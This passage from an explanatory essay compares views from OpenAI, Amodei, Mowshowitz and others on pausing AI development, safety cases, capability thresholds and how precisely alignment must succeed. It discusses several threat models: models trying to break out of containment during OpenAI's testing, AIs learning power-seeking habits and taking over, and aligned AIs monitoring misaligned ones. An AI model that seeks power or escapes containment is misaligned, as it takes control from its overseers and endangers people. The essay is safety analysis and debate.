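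OpenAI puts more weight on evidence at each stage. It has proposed safety cases for training. Safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" because new abilities at each level of capability make a rigorous case hard to write, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

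OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. In effect, OpenAI assumes its models will have errors and tries to make those errors survivable. That seems sensible while containment works, but the company doesn't yet know how well containment will hold against much more capable models.

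### A disagreement that turns on scaling

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models are different, and that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

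Someone who shares LeCun's doubts could use the bacteria argument against Amodei's proposal. If dangerous AI requires a different design, researchers may learn little about it from another two years with language models. Slowing down would also delay the benefits, which Amodei himself thinks could include cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. This person and Amodei could agree on how precisely a superintelligence must be aligned and still disagree about slowing down now.

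The scaling question also affects what a limit should measure. OpenAI wants to base its capability thresholds partly on perplexity, the exponential of the loss in a scaling law, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Perplexity would be a natural measure if danger came mostly from larger pre-training runs. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report relaying TechCrunch, says Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between labs. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

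Those missed gains can be large, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the model as equally capable at every reasoning setting, which is presumably why OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations.

Amodei's speed limits target AI's contribution to AI research, which he considers the main cause of the recent acceleration. OpenAI shares part of this concern. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

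### A disagreement that turns on precision

Amodei and Mowshowitz both think dangerous AI could arrive soon, but Amodei wants to slow development, while Mowshowitz would rather not build superintelligence at all. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

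In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the worry about China is manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, a question he credits to Scott Alexander. This is a good test because it removes the problem of rivals and leaves the question of whether the benefits justify the risk, which depends heavily on whether developers can make the errors small enough.

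Suppose that if AI development continued at full speed, the first AI able to take over would have an alignment error of 0.3, and that two more years of research would reduce this to 0.1. If people could survive an error of up to 0.5, slowing down would be unnecessary. If they could survive up to 0.2, slowing down for those two years would prevent a catastrophe. If they could survive only 0.01, two years would be far too short, and they would need to halt until someone found a much better method. All three recommendations can follow from the same forecast of AI progress.

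Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would notice if it couldn't. Amodei partly answered this in his January essay, where he wrote that pessimists rely on a "hidden assumption" that AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". If an AI instead has many loosely connected motives, an error in one might not determine everything it does.

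In *On the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replies that the supposed assumption is the conclusion of a careful argument. Another reply is that an AI could be dangerous without being single-minded. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider an AI guided by many competing habits learned in training. Training selects habits because they are useful, and gaining power is useful for many purposes, so some of them may lead the AI to seek power. The paper adds that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, even though people don't pursue one consistent goal either. This weakens Amodei's reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that a small error would be enough to cause a takeover.

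The precision question also underlies a dispute about whether people should eventually let AIs take charge. An AI that people can overrule has more room for error than one that rules without human correction, which needs values very close to the right ones. Critics call the plan to hand over control "handoverism", and the policy writer Dean Ball has described it as a silent consensus among AI developers. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, rejects that description. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using aligned AIs to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks the alternatives to a handover are too unstable to last, so he would rather not build superintelligence.

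### When misuse matters as much

People who think alignment tolerates large errors still have reason to worry about AI, because a tyrant could use an obedient AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misaligned general AI risks a takeover and that aligned general AI risks catastrophic misuse. Someone can use an AI to seize power even if it is aligned only to a certain degree. If that degree is easy to reach, a large error tolerance makes takeover by AI less likely but a human dictatorship easier to build.

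They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse because they make AI better at doing what its operator wants. They recommend work on robustness, on controlling AI systems from outside and especially on good governance, but they don't conclude that developers should leave AI misaligned. Anyone in the right-hand column has a strong reason to adopt these priorities, and someone in the lower row could too, since existing AI is capable enough for serious misuse.

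### What AI researchers say about difficulty

At least one large survey of AI researchers has covered alignment separately from timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system optimising for only some of what people care about will often push the rest to extreme values. They then rated how hard this problem was compared with other problems in AI, and 57% answered "harder" or "much harder".

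This wording measures how difficult researchers expect the problem to be, not how exact a solution must be. A researcher could answer "much harder" because she thinks the tolerance is tiny, or because she thinks it is generous but present methods produce very large errors. Distinguishing these reasons would require a survey question about how likely a catastrophe would be if a capable AI had a particular flaw.
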